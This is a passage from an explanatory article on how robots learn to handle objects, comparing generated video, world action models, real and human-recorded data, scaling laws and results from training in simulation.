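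If the lace passes through itself in the generated video, the inverse dynamics model will still label the robot's movements, and the policy will learn a motion that could never work. Jang and colleagues replayed the labeled movements on a simulated copy of the robot to find out which network caused such errors, and traced most of them to the video model.

Generation also took a lot of computing time. The team needed 54 hours on 1,500 GPUs to make 240,000 runs for a simulated kitchen benchmark, or about 20 GPU minutes per run. The total of 81,000 GPU hours is almost four times what SONIC used for 400 years of simulated practice. People still had to supply the starting images, although a photograph takes far less work than a demonstration.

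### Acting inside generated video

A DreamGen clip plays from beginning to end without anyone being able to intervene. For a policy to practise inside a video, the model has to predict what its movements will do:

p(V | o, A)

A video world model is a forward model, which predicts the consequences of movements. A physics simulator also does this, using equations. An inverse dynamics model instead infers movements from their consequences.

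*Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* (2026) describes a recent NVIDIA video world model for two-armed robots. The model receives a starting image, a description of the scene and a timed sequence of movements. Different robots record movements in different units, so software first converts them into a common list of 59 numbers, and a mask marks which numbers apply. The same list can describe camera motion, and a user can switch between moving the camera and moving the arms without restarting the video.

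The model generates video eight frames at a time. According to a Korean-language summary, *NVIDIA, 행동과 제어 입력에 반응해 다음 장면을 생성하는 Cosmos 3 월드 시뮬레이션* (2026), it produces 48.1 frames a second on one GPU, faster than the video's playback rate of 30 frames a second. A policy acting in the simulation therefore receives new frames about every quarter of a second of simulated time and uses them to choose its next movements.

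To untie the shoelace, the policy would move a gripper to the loose end and pull, and the model would show the bow coming apart. If the policy pulled on a loop instead, the model should show the knot tightening. For the robot data, NVIDIA's text input describes only the starting scene, which presumably makes the model less likely to show a success just because the text mentioned one. But a model trained mostly on successful demonstrations has seen few examples of bad pulls, which is one reason Zhu is interested in failures.

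Researchers could use a simulator of this kind to compare policies before trying them on a robot, or to train policies by reinforcement learning. Training demands more of the simulator. Wang and colleagues note that a learned simulator may rank policies well and still be unsafe for improving them, because a policy can exploit its mistakes. Policies already do this in physics simulators. In a video model, a policy might discover that a certain jerk of the arm makes the knot vanish. According to the Korean summary, NVIDIA's own report leaves the model's usefulness for training and testing policies to separate validation.

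Jang thinks a true world model has to respond to actions in this way, but video of people has no motor commands to learn from. The essay proposes using language instead, with dense captions such as "grasping the handle" for each part of the footage. The model would then learn what usually follows when a person intends to do something. Captions give much coarser control than 59 numbers, since "pull the lace" does not specify how hard or in which direction.

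### Predicting frames and movements together

A world action model makes the video model itself the policy, so developers don't need to build a separate synthetic dataset. As *Unifying Embodied Foundation Models via a Model-to-Policy Formulation* (2026) defines it, a vision-language-action model (VLA) mainly predicts movements, while a world action model predicts the future camera views as well:

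p(V, A | o, c) = p(V | o, c) × p(A | o, V)

The right-hand side describes the same two steps as DreamGen, generating a video and recovering the movements from it. The last term omits the instruction c because the frames already show what the robot should do.

DreamZero uses one network to generate both video frames and the robot's movements, removing noise from the two at the same time. In *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026) built it from a 14-billion-parameter version of WAN2.1 and trained it on about 500 hours of teleoperation with an AgiBot G1, a two-armed robot on wheels. They chose one network over two separate ones because they expected the movements to match the video more closely.

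Given camera images of a tied shoe, DreamZero predicts the next 1.6 seconds as eight video frames and 48 robot movements. The robot carries out the movements, and the program replaces the predicted frames with what the cameras recorded. If the gripper missed the lace, the next prediction starts from footage of the miss. Prediction errors therefore do not accumulate from one round to the next, the way they would in a long generated clip.

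DreamZero was tested on ten tasks that did not appear in its robot data, including untying shoelaces. Ye and colleagues found that most of its failures came from video prediction, and that the arms followed whatever the model had predicted. For example, if the model predicts that the gripper will pull the wrong end of the lace, the real gripper pulls that end too.

Speed was a serious problem. A simple version on one GPU took 5.7 seconds to compute those 1.6 seconds of movement. Ye and colleagues cut this to 0.15 seconds with a series of optimisations and two very powerful GPUs. The robot kept moving on its previous predictions while the network computed new ones. One optimisation was to train the network to produce clean movements while the picture was still mostly noise, since the robot does not need a sharp picture. This change reduced progress on a table-clearing task from 83% to 74%.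 The system makes about seven predictions a second, compared with more than 20 for VLAs on consumer hardware.

The equation also shows how a world action model could ease the data shortage. Only the last term, p(A | o, V), needs recordings of robot movements. Anyone's video can help train p(V | o, c). *Ego4WAM* (2026), a study of training on first-person footage, divides its model into a video branch and an action branch for this reason. Data with recorded movements trains both branches, while video alone trains only the video branch.

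It is less clear whether the robot benefits from predicting frames while it works. In one version of the *Ego4WAM* design, the action branch uses only the current view and ignores the predicted frames. Wang and colleagues report that some recent systems benefit mostly from having learned to predict frames, and little from predicting them during the task. If so, developers could skip the prediction at run time and save much of the computation, though Ye and colleagues found that skipping it in DreamZero saved very little time.

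One base model can now support several of these uses. *Cosmos 3* (2026), NVIDIA's report on the model behind its steerable simulator, describes versions that predict video from a robot's movements, recover a vehicle's motion from video and control a robot. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) reports that in November 2026 NVIDIA introduced GR00T 2, a world action model built on Cosmos.

GR00T 2's training data resembles Zhu's pyramid without the synthetic layer. *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026) lists about 403,000 hours of first-person human video, 10,000 hours of people using hand-held grippers and 23,500 hours of teleoperation. More human video raised the model's average progress on 72 real-robot tasks from 50% to 70%.

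### Learned and written simulators compared

Learning physics from footage instead of writing it as equations has large practical consequences:

| | Physics simulator | Video world model |
|---|---|---|
| What developers supply | Equations, 3D shapes, weights and friction | Footage, plus some recorded robot movements |
| Adding an object | Someone has to model it | A photograph may be enough |
| Consistency | The same rules apply at every step | Objects may merge, vanish or ignore the robot |
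| Force and touch | Approximate values for every contact | None in ordinary video |
| Scoring an attempt | The program reads exact positions | A person or another model judges the picture |

Shoelaces are a good example of where a learned model helps. To simulate one with equations, a developer needs a model of a soft cord that bends, stretches and rubs against itself. A video model doesn't need this if its training footage includes enough people tying and untying their shoes. However, Wang and colleagues think physics-based models should in principle handle unfamiliar conditions better, if their friction and material values are right.

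The lack of fixed rules becomes a bigger problem in long videos. Each new frame depends on earlier generated ones, so a small mistake in the shape of the knot can grow. Suppose that untying a shoe takes 30 seconds, or 113 batches of eight frames, and that each batch has a 1% chance of introducing a serious mistake. Only about a third of the videos would have no serious mistakes. Physics simulators make errors too, but they don't usually change the number of laces.

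*Cosmos 3 splits physics simulation from rendering* (O’Shei, 2026) explains that NVIDIA tried to limit this drift by training the model on its own generated frames, so that it learns to continue from imperfect ones. O’Shei still considers a physics engine far more reliable for working out the contacts. Another of NVIDIA's new Cosmos models leaves motion and contact to a conventional simulator and generates only realistic camera images. That fixes the simulation's appearance, but someone again has to model the lace.

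Neither approach handles force well. A physics simulator at least calculates it, though the friction value may be wrong. In a video, a gripper pinching a lace gently looks almost the same as one pinching it hard, so an inverse dynamics model has little information for estimating the force. A policy trained on its output could copy the motion perfectly but still let the lace slip because the grip is too weak.

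Generated clips are also harder to score than simulations. A simulator can check directly whether the two ends of the lace are apart. Jang and colleagues used vision-language models to judge whether generated clips followed the instruction and obeyed physics, and they acknowledge that these models sometimes hallucinate.

NVIDIA uses both video models and simulation. Docca describes how the company MicroAGI improves GR00T 2 by reinforcement learning in a physics simulator so that a robot arm can swap Ethernet cables. NVIDIA has also released a tool that turns video of people into simulated robot demonstrations. In these cases the video model gives the robot a broad starting skill, and the simulator lets it practice repeatedly.

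### The claim to test

All of these uses depend on the claim that web video contains physical knowledge that robot data lacks, and that a robot can use this knowledge. DreamGen's 2,884 runs show how a GR1 reaches, grips and lets go, but not what a bow does when someone pulls a loose end. If the robot can still untie a bow, that knowledge must have come from outside those runs.

VLAs also learn from the web, but mainly from text and still images. Ye and colleagues give the example of asking a robot to move a Coke can to a picture of Taylor Swift. A VLA can recognise the singer and combine this with a movement it learned from robot data. But what it learned from the web does not help it untie a shoelace if its robot data doesn't include that motion. On this view, video teaches a robot how to carry out tasks it has learned about from text and images.

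A fair test would train two copies of the same network on the same robot data, after first training one of them on web video. Both would then attempt motions that don't appear in the robot data. If the claim is right, the copy trained on video should do clearly better. If it improves only on familiar motions in new rooms, the video has probably just helped it cope with unfamiliar scenes. The testers would also have to search the robot data for similar motions, since a robot that has pulled a drawstring has already learned part of how to untie a shoe.

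Jang cites DreamZero as evidence that the transfer works, since it attempted shoelaces, ironing and handshakes without robot examples of those tasks. But DreamZero both started from a video model and learned to predict frames during its robot training, so either difference could explain a better result than VLAs.

### What Jang considers unsolved

Jang acknowledges that the method still performs poorly and calls the current results the "AI Slop" phase. The robot approaches from the right direction and touches plausible places, but it does not carry out the task accurately or reliably. Jang attributes this to the model having to do two hard things together, extracting a skill from what is usually third-person footage of people and fitting that skill to a body that moves differently.

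How much a robot can learn from human video depends on its body. To pick up a credit card from a table, a person slides a fingertip under the card's edge and pinches. A robot with a simple gripper would have to push the card to the edge of the table and clamp it from the side. Human video contains many examples of the first method and very few of the second, so the robot would need its own data to learn the second. Jang therefore favours humanoids, which could copy people more directly.

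However, movements are harder to recover from video when the robot's hand is more humanlike. A simple gripper only opens and closes, while a humanlike hand may have dozens of motors, and many combinations of their positions can look similar on camera. Jang expects robots with more moving parts to need more robot data, and says nobody yet knows how much. Ye and colleagues think humanlike robots may still have the advantage because they can learn from much more video.

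Touch is also missing. Jang hypothesizes that a model with a strong grasp of video will need only a little force and touch data, much as DreamZero needed relatively little movement data, but no one has demonstrated this. Precision is a related weakness. Ye and colleagues say DreamZero has trouble with tasks that allow less than a centimetre of error, such as inserting a key.

Models also lose track of events over time. DreamZero's visual memory covers only 6.6 seconds. Jang thinks better designs and longer memories will extend prediction from seconds to hours, but considers coherence over days or weeks an open research question.

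Finally, someone has to record the 100 million hours. Jang wants footage of ordinary life, recorded without disrupting it. Wrist cameras and touch sensors would make the recordings more useful but would make people less willing to wear the equipment all day. If only paid workers will wear it, the supply of footage again depends on how many a company can hire. Smart glasses could solve this if enough people bought them, though Jang says that has not happened yet.

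## The case for collecting real experience

Sergey Levine thinks robots should learn mainly from what robots do in the real world. Levine is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, which collects much of its data by teleoperation. In the essay *Sporks of AGI* (2025), Levine classes simulation, videos of people and recordings from hand-held grippers as surrogate data, which researchers use because it is easier to get than the robot data they want. Levine compares surrogate data to a spork, which can serve as a fork or a spoon but is not very good as either.

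Levine is happy to add surrogate data to robot data. The essay argues against the hope that it could make most robot data unnecessary.

### Why substitutes might stop helping

Surrogate data can teach a policy only those behaviours that appear in the data and also work on the real robot. For example, a simple gripper can't pick up a credit card the way a person does, and a simulated gripper might pick it up in a way that real friction would not allow. Researchers can increase the number of usable behaviours by improving the simulator or by giving people grippers to hold, but they have to guess which differences between the surrogate and the real robot matter.

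Levine next claims that stronger models use less of this overlap because they are better at telling surrogate data from real data. Suppose a cup needs a grip of 2 newtons in simulation but 3 in reality, because the simulated friction is slightly wrong, and half the training data comes from each. A network that can't tell simulated images from real ones will settle on about 2.5 newtons for both. A more powerful network may detect the cleaner edges in the simulated images and learn to use 2 newtons for those and 3 for the real ones. It makes fewer errors in training, but the simulated runs no longer affect how hard it squeezes a real cup.

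Researchers can try to prevent this by hiding the differences between simulated and real scenes, for example by giving the policy only depth images, in which the two look more alike. But then the policy can't read a label or tell a clean plate from a greasy one. Levine thinks hiding information weakens the model, since large models are useful mainly because they find patterns nobody told them to look for.

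### Testing the premises

Many readers told Levine that the essay was obvious. One commented that real experience is of course the best training data, and that the useful question is how much of it a robot needs. The reader added that a tennis player can get quite good through drills before facing strong opponents. Levine replied that about half of the readers who found the argument obvious thought it was obviously right, and the other half obviously wrong.

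The claim about overlap is true almost by definition, although the size of the overlap has to be measured. The claim about stronger models is much less certain. In the cup example, the stronger network was right to separate the two cases, because the real cup would have slipped from a grip of 2 newtons. Separating them does harm only if the network also stops using what the simulation got right, such as where to put the fingers. Language models can easily distinguish French from English and still answer a question in one language using facts learned in the other.

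In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch, Levine and colleagues at Physical Intelligence and the Georgia Institute of Technology tested a version of this premise using recordings of people. They pretrained copies of the company's π0.5 policy, each on more varied robot data than the last. They then trained each copy on a specific task, with and without recordings of people who wore cameras on their heads and wrists. The recordings always included something missing from the robot data for that task. For example, the robot data showed eggs going into cartons, and the human recordings showed people sorting eggs by colour.

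The recordings did not help the copies with little or no robot pretraining, but just three to five hours of them per task helped the fully pretrained policy a lot. Its success rate rose from 32% to 71% at tidying a spice rack in an unfamiliar kitchen, and from 25% to 50% at tidying a dresser top. Its accuracy at sorting eggs rose from 57% to 78%.

Kareer and colleagues also found that, with little pretraining, the networks' internal representations of human and robot recordings formed separate clusters. The clusters merged as the robot data became more varied. A simple reading of Levine's premise would predict the opposite, that a better-trained model would separate the two kinds of data more.

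However, the experiment supports Levine's conclusion, because the robot data made the human recordings useful. The experiment varied the robot data but not the size of the network, so a larger network might still separate human and robot data more. The evidence that the network merges them is a two-dimensional plot of averaged features, which could overlap even if the network still distinguishes hands from grippers. Experiments that mix simulated and real demonstrations in different proportions test simulated data more directly.

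### What a robot can learn from practice in simulation

In *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Levine why robots can't learn from simulators the way pilots do. Levine answered that a pilot in a simulator is learning to fly a real plane and knows that passengers' lives will depend on it. A model trained on both simulated and real data has no such goal and learns the two as separate tasks, more like someone trying to win a video game about flying.

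Patel suggested giving the model that goal by scoring its simulated practice on how much it improves real performance. Levine agreed that this could work in principle, but said it requires being able to train for real performance first. Language models can now learn from synthetic text because they first learned from a lot of human text. Levine expects simulation to become more useful for robots in the same way, once a model has a good foundation of real experience.

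Levine also claimed that experience a system creates for itself can't teach it anything new about the world. The system can rehearse movements and work out what would have happened if it had acted differently, but new information about the world has to come from somewhere else. Traditionally, programmers supplied it by writing equations. Levine now thinks the best simulators will probably be learned models, which get their information from real experience.

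This is right about information, but a robot can gain a great deal of skill without new information. Understanding AI gives the example of a Google DeepMind program that became better at Go than the best humans by playing only against itself. Self-play taught the program nothing new about the rules, but it found much better ways to play. SONIC's simulated humanoids improved in a similar way. This kind of practice works well if the simulator gets the rules or physics right, which is much easier for Go or walking than for folding a towel.

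The claim also doesn't rule out video world models. A model trained on footage of millions of people brings in outside information, because those people were handling real objects. Levine's point applies best to a robot that practises inside a model built only from its own limited experience.

Some researchers are much keener on simulation. Pulkit Agrawal, a roboticist at MIT, said in OPB's *ChatGPT can help write an essay* (2025) that three hours of simulation can produce 100 days of data. He also doubts that today's robot models will work with current training methods.

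### Whether real data is too expensive

Levine thinks researchers overestimate the cost of real data. In the interview *Sergey Levine on Why Real-World Data Will Define Physical AI* (Heater, 2026), he compared collecting it to building a house or a bridge. It takes money, equipment and trained workers, and researchers usually don't enjoy the work, but it is an ordinary industrial project. Inventing a technology to avoid that work could well be harder.

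Reading a large language model's training text would take about 770 million hours. Paying robot operators $20 an hour for that long would cost roughly $15 billion, not counting the robots. That is far beyond a university's budget, but perhaps not a large technology company's. Levine expects most of the data to come eventually from robots that already do useful work. A million robots working eight hours a day would record 770 million hours in a little over three months. Levine says the problem would then be deciding how much of the data to throw out.

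Levine also gave Heater two examples of what real data has already achieved. In the project that produced Open X-Embodiment, Levine and colleagues trained one model on data from more than 30 laboratories and sent it back to some of them to test. Its success rate was on average 50% higher than that of the models the laboratories had developed for their own robots. In late 2025, Benjie Holson, a former colleague of Levine's, published a list of tasks that he expected to be hard for robots, such as washing a frying pan and making a peanut butter sandwich. Researchers at Physical Intelligence got their existing model to do almost all of them by training it on a little extra data for each, without having to invent anything new.

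These examples show that a modest amount of the right data can teach a robot a specific task, but not that the resulting policy is dependable. Levine told Heater that a robot that makes nine good sandwiches still has to deal with the tenth when it falls on the floor.

The value of an hour of real data also depends on what the robot is doing. Levine borrows the "zone of proximal development" from child psychology, meaning tasks a learner can start but not yet do well. Robots should work in that zone, where they make mistakes and can learn from correcting them. A model may stop learning anything from a very repetitive task after a few hours. Physical Intelligence has tried more varied jobs, including assembling boxes at a chocolate factory and making coffee in its office.

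Collecting real data can also get cheaper as robots improve. Once a robot has decent motor skills, a person can correct its decisions without steering it, either by talking to it or by watching the recording later and writing down what it should have done. Correcting physical mistakes still requires someone to steer the robot.

### Putting narrow robots to work first

Levine's plan requires robots that are already good enough to deploy. Deepak Pathak of Skild AI told Understanding AI that this creates a "chicken-and-egg problem", since robots have to do useful work to collect data on the job, but they probably need a lot of data before they can do that work. Pathak's answer is to find data that does not depend on commercial robots, which for Skild means mostly simulation and video.

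Goldberg, who made the 100,000-year estimate, argues instead that companies should use conventional engineering to make robots useful at narrow jobs now, and then learn from the data those robots record. These conventional methods, which he calls "good old-fashioned engineering", or GOFE, include calculating which joint angles will put a gripper in a given place, planning a path that avoids obstacles, and filtering noise out of sensor readings. Engineers can test each method separately and replace it when a better one comes along. Many of the methods need no training data, so they can get a robot working before any exists.

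Ambi Robotics, the company Goldberg co-founded, uses this approach to sort parcels:

1. Engineers combine learned models with conventional methods to build a machine that sorts parcels well enough for a customer to use.
2. The machine works on its own, but drops a parcel a few times an hour, and a person helps out.
3. The machine records its work, including the failures.
4. Ambi uses the recordings to improve the sorting and to develop a related skill, stacking parcels.

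Goldberg's figures allow a rough estimate of how reliable the machines had to be. Sorting 100 million parcels in 22 robot-years works out at about 520 an hour per machine. A machine that drops three an hour fails about 0.6% of the time. At that rate, the machines would have recorded close to 600,000 dropped parcels to learn from over the four years. Customers wanted the parcels sorted anyway, so collecting the data added little cost.

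Goldberg also cites Waymo, whose robot taxis collect data while carrying passengers and get help from remote operators in unfamiliar situations. He says he has been told that Waymo combines learned models with conventional engineering.

The weak point is moving from one skill to the next. Sorting and stacking are quite different, but both involve parcels in a warehouse. Goldberg expects companies to keep expanding into neighbouring skills until they have enough varied data for a general-purpose robot, but it isn't clear how many steps lie between handling parcels and handling towels. In *Sergey Levine*, Levine gave Peterman a more extreme example. A robot that welds cars can record a million welds a month, but a model trained on them will probably only learn to weld cars, which the robot could already do.

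Levine described a trade-off between starting with structured jobs and starting with homes. Structured jobs let a company deploy robots sooner, but each hour of data teaches the robots less. Starting with homes takes longer and requires solving harder safety problems, but learning is then faster. Parcel sorting falls between welding and housework, because the objects vary a lot while the task and surroundings hardly change.

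Goldberg and Levine disagree less about the final result than about how to get there. As CITRIS's *Robot butlers on the horizon* notes, Goldberg published a second paper in *Science Robotics* in 2025, a debate among roboticists over the statement "Data will solve robotics and automation". In his editorial, Goldberg accepts that data eventually will. He agrees with the computer scientist Rich Sutton, whose essay *The Bitter Lesson* argues that general methods using large amounts of data and computing power tend to beat methods built on human expertise. But Goldberg doubts that investors and the public will wait long enough for data alone to work, so he wants useful robots in the meantime.

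Levine told Heater that neither more data for today's technology nor better technology will be enough on its own. Researchers should learn what to invent next from each tenfold increase in data, and each invention changes what data is worth collecting. For example, it would be a waste to collect thousands of hours of teleoperation data for a skill that robots could soon learn by trial and error.

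### Recording people instead of robots

A company can also collect real experience without a robot. In May 2026 the start-up Shift offered to clean New York apartments for free. According to Understanding AI, its cleaners wore baseball caps with cameras under the brims, and the company planned to sell the recordings to robotics companies. Other companies have people wear gloves or exoskeletons that make them move more like a robot, or give them a gripper to hold.

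As Scale Labs, the research arm of Scale AI, explains, data that closely matches a robot is easier to learn from but harder to collect in bulk. The main methods make this trade-off differently:

| Method | Advantage | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Records the actual robot's movements | Human speed and, often, any sense of touch for the operator |
| Hand-held gripper | People work directly on the object with a copy of the robot's gripper | The rest of the robot's arm, which may not be able to follow |
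| Glove or exoskeleton | Captures detailed hand movements | The robot's own motors and reach |
| Head camera | People work normally at full speed | Force, and fingers that the hand or object hides |

The RAI Institute, a robotics research organisation, notes that teleoperators have to translate their movements into a distant workspace. A hand-held gripper avoids this. It also avoids most of the difficulty of copying a human hand, because the person handles objects with the same tool the robot will use.

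One experiment suggests that little is lost when people demonstrate tasks with a hand-held gripper instead of a robot. *Imitation Learning with Precisely Labeled Human Demonstrations* (2025) gives the gripper a distinctive colour so that software can easily find it in each image and match it to a 3D model to calculate its position. Policies trained only on these human demonstrations did 88.1% as well on average as policies trained on robot demonstrations, and adding them to robot demonstrations improved the results further. But these tests took place in simulation, where contacts are simpler than real ones.

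Head cameras are cheaper and get in the way less, but their recordings are harder to use. The RAI Institute points out that fingers often disappear from view when someone handles a small object, which is when their exact position matters most. Kareer and colleagues did not try to estimate how far each hand was open, and relied on robot data to teach the gripper when to close.

NVIDIA's EgoScale project has tested how far these recordings can go. Yuke Zhu described it in the June 2026 talk that Leiphone transcribed. The team tracked people's wrists and fingers in first-person video and treated each person as if they were a robot. Training then had three stages:

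1. The model learned to predict hand movements using only human video.
2. It trained on matched recordings of people and robots, to connect human movements with the robot's.
3. It trained on a small amount of robot data for the specific task.

Less than 1% of the data came from real robots. When the team increased the human video from 1,000 to 20,000 hours, performance rose almost exactly linearly with the logarithm of the hours. Zhu concluded that more video should keep improving the model.

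A trend like this means that multiplying the data by the same factor always gives the same gain. If it continued, matching the improvement from 1,000 to 20,000 hours would take 400,000 hours, and matching it again would take 8 million. The 100 million hours that Joel Jang hopes to see recorded would give almost three more gains of that size. Each gain could still be small, though, and the trend must eventually flatten because a robot's success rate can't exceed 100%.

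One percent of 20,000 hours is still 200 hours, a substantial amount of teleoperation. As the human data grows, robot data could become a smaller share of the total without the robot needing any less of it.

Another roboticist, Eric Jang, used to think household robots would need millions of hours of teleoperation data, collected in customers' homes much as Tesla collected driving data from its cars. He now thinks a model can learn to generalise from a broad source of other data and then learn to control a particular robot from a small amount of that robot's data.

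### Whether human recordings are second best

Recordings of people show real hands moving real objects, but Levine still counts them as surrogate data because the body is not a robot's. Someone has to decide which part of a human hand corresponds to which part of a gripper, and some human movements have no robot counterpart. A model can also easily distinguish images of hands from images of robots.

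Joel Jang doesn't consider human recordings second best, because they can cover far more of ordinary life than robot demonstrations do. On this view, robot data mainly teaches the model how to use a particular body.

Kareer and colleagues' results make the line between real and surrogate data look less sharp. For sorting eggs and tidying the dresser, human recordings worked almost as well as a similar amount of data from the robot being tested. For clearing a table, the robot's own data was clearly better. The team then collected 400 table-clearing demonstrations with a different robot, a UR5, and these also helped, but less than data from the robot being tested. So human recordings behaved much like data from another robot.

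How closely a recording matches a robot's own experience therefore depends on the robot. A reader of Levine's essay argued that a humanlike robot hand has more in common with a human hand than with a simple gripper. If so, a company building humanoids might do better to record people than to teleoperate robots with grippers.

Levine and NVIDIA also disagree about the order of training. Levine told Peterman that robot data should come first because it gives the model a physical understanding to connect everything else to. He compared this to a person watching someone cook, who can learn "add salt" without working out the cook's muscle movements if they have used a salt shaker before. The experiment by Kareer and colleagues supports this order, since human recordings helped only after plenty of robot pretraining. EgoScale starts with human video and adds robot data at the end, and it seems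 to work too. The two results could both be right, because EgoScale used thousands of hours of human video and Kareer and colleagues used only a few hours per task. A small set of human recordings may help only after robot pretraining, but a very large set may be able to replace much of that pretraining.

### A scaling law without simulation

Language-model developers were willing to spend heavily on data and computing because they had scaling laws, which predict how much a model will improve as it grows. The robotics company Generalist has reported a similar law for physical experience. Its GEN-0 post, from November 2025, describes pretraining on 270,000 hours of real manipulation data, with about 10,000 hours more arriving each week. The error in predicting the next movements on later tasks fell according to a power law:

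L(D) = (D₀ / D)^α

Here L is the prediction error after further training on a task, D is the amount of pretraining data, and D₀ and α are constants fitted to the results. A larger α means extra data reduces the error more. If α were 0.1, for example, ten times as much data would cut the error by about 21%, and halving the error would take about 1,000 times as much.

Generalist also found that a network had to be large enough to benefit from more data. Models with about 1 billion parameters stopped learning from new data during pretraining, while those with 7 billion or more kept improving. Some earlier disappointing results with large robot datasets may therefore be due to networks that were too small.

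GEN-1, trained on nearly twice as many hours, needed only about an hour of robot data to learn each of its simple jobs, and GEN-1.5 could often do a short task after one demonstration. These results are the best evidence so far that more real experience keeps improving the models at a scale far beyond what laboratories can collect by teleoperation.

But GEN-1's half-million hours came from devices that people wore, so by Levine's definition the strongest results for real data come from surrogate data. They support his view that physical experience is worth collecting in bulk, but weaken his case that most of it has to come from robots. The scaling law also predicts the error in a policy's predicted movements, and lower error doesn't translate directly into more completed tasks. A policy can get slightly better at predicting every movement of a towel fold and still fail to separate two layers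 of cloth.

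## Whether skills learned in simulation transfer to handling objects

Krishna's team at Ai2 expects a robot arm that has practised only in simulation to handle real objects if its practice was varied enough. Levine expects it to succeed only at behaviours the simulator reproduces accurately, so most tasks would still need a lot of real data. Jang's case for video implies that training in simulation will work poorly for objects nobody can model well, such as shoelaces.

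Since late 2025, several groups have tested policies trained with little or no real robot data. Their results support Ai2's position on picking up and moving rigid objects, but are uneven on fitting parts together. The groups have hardly tested policies on cloth or liquids.

### Picking and placing without real data

In March 2026, Ai2 tested whether a policy trained only in simulation would work on a real robot. According to its paper, *MolmoB0T*, most roboticists believed that such a policy would first need at least some real data or extra training for each task. The team trained only on its 1.7 million simulated runs. Generating them took about 6,500 GPU hours, which works out to $2 to $5 per hour of robot data at cloud prices.

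The tests used DROID, a standard research setup with a Franka arm on a table. For comparison, the team ran two policies from Physical Intelligence, π0 and the newer π0.5. Both had trained on more than 10,000 hours of real data and then on real recordings from the DROID setup. Each policy attempted ten tasks, such as putting a banana in a bowl or a pill bottle on a towel, in each of four rooms, with three trials per task.

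| Policy | Robot data | Kitchen | Workroom | Bedroom | Office | All 120 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoBot | simulated | 70% | 90% | 87% | 70% | 79.2% |
| MolmoBot-Pi0 | simulated | 53% | 60% | 23% | 50% | 46.7% |
| π0.5 | real | 63% | 27% | 10% | 57% | 39.2% |
| π0 | real | 20% | 3% | 0% | 13% | 9.2% |

MolmoBot-Pi0 serves as a control because it has the same network design as π0, so the rise from π0's 9.2% to MolmoBot-Pi0's 46.7% comes mainly from the training data. MolmoBot learned from the same simulated runs as MolmoBot-Pi0, so the further rise to 79.2% comes from its network, which starts from a newer vision-language model and also sees a camera frame from half a second earlier. *MolmoB0T* attributes the advantage over real-data policies to data, but nearly half of the difference between π0 and MolmoBot appeared only when the team changed the network. MolmoBot-Pi0 beat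 π0.5 by only nine trials in 120, which could easily be chance.

Camera positions also affected the comparison. The DROID recordings mostly show the scene from over the robot's left or right shoulder, while Ai2's simulated cameras could be almost anywhere. In the kitchen, where the real camera had the familiar shoulder view, MolmoBot beat π0.5 by only two trials in 30, and MolmoBot-Pi0 did worse than π0.5. Most of MolmoBot's overall lead came from the workroom and bedroom, where it succeeded in 53 of 60 trials and π0.5 in 11. Coping with an unfamiliar camera position is an advantage that simulation can easily provide, but it is different from being better at grasping.

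The test also suited MolmoBot because all its simulated training with the Franka arm involved picking things up and putting them down, while π0.5 was built for a much wider range of tasks. Even so, MolmoBot was trained without any data from real robots and succeeded in almost four-fifths of its trials in unfamiliar rooms. That is enough to refute the view that simulated training for object handling must always be supplemented with real data.

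A policy trained on real data can also struggle in simulation. π0.5, for example, averaged only 10% on Ai2's simulated tests.

### Opening doors

Ai2's results with doors were much weaker. The team trained a policy for a wheeled, two-armed robot only on simulated door opening, and it succeeded 78% of the time in simulation. In nine trials on three real doors, the robot grasped the handle four times and opened the door twice. Hardware faults occurred in five trials, including both successful ones. Two of the doors had handles on the right, which was uncommon in the training data. With so few trials and so many faults, it's impossible to tell whether the simulated training or the robot's hardware was responsible for the poor results.

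Xue, He and colleagues (2025) ran a better test of door opening in *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer*. They trained a policy entirely in simulation for a Unitree G1 humanoid to open a door and walk through it, using an ordinary colour camera. On real doors, the policy succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 80% for people with months of experience steering the same robot remotely and 60% for people with less than a day. It was also about a quarter faster than the experienced operators.

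Training had three phases:

1. A "teacher" policy learned by trial and error, with access to the exact position of the door and the forces on the robot's hands.
2. A "student" policy learned to copy the teacher using only camera images and readings from the robot's own body.
3. The student practised by itself, scored mainly on whether it got through the door.

In the last phase, the student learned to keep the handle in view, which the teacher had never needed to do. A policy that only copies demonstrations has no chance to discover what it must do to see well with its own camera.

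The policy trained in simulation matched an expert operator steering the humanoid with a virtual-reality headset, so it was at least as good as the demonstrations an operator could have supplied. This does not make the robot as good at opening doors as a person, because steering a humanoid with a headset is awkward. Xue and colleagues also had to do a lot of engineering for one kind of task. They divided door opening into stages, wrote a scoring rule for each, and modelled details such as the moment when the latch releases.

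### Simulated pretraining compared with real pretraining

Simulation could also replace the broad pretraining that comes before a policy learns specific tasks. In *InternData-A1*, Tian, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this by training π0's network only on simulated robot data, starting from the same vision-language model as Physical Intelligence. Their dataset has 630,000 runs, or 7,433 hours, of 70 tasks on four types of robot. They then gave their model and the official π0 the same further training on each test task.

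On 49 simulated tasks, the model pretrained on simulated data succeeded 60% of the time in tidy scenes and 26.5% in cluttered ones. The official π0 succeeded 55% and 20% of the time, and a copy with no robot pretraining succeeded 23.5% and 2.5% of the time. On five fairly simple real tasks, such as sorting rubbish and sweeping, the model pretrained on simulated data outperformed the official π0 by about six percentage points. The two performed about equally well on four harder real tasks: folding clothes, sorting industrial parts, unscrewing bottle caps and zipping a bag.

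The results on the harder tasks are more surprising, because π0 was designed for that sort of work and the tests used a robot that was new to both models. Both models had trained on these tasks before the test, so the results show that simulated experience can be as good a starting point as a large private collection of real data. They don't show that a robot can learn to fold clothes in simulation and then fold real ones.

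Tian and colleagues also tested ten of the 70 tasks without real robot data, and the average success rate was above 50%. The robot closed a microwave in 87% of trials and a box in 63%, and it passed an object from one hand to the other in 57%. They chose the ten tasks, and none involved folding or pouring, although the simulated dataset included both.

*InternVLA-A1* (2026) describes a later model from the makers of the simulated dataset. That dataset supplied 64% of the model's pretraining examples, and the rest came from other sources, including real robots and videos of people.

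### Training on objects that AI agents design

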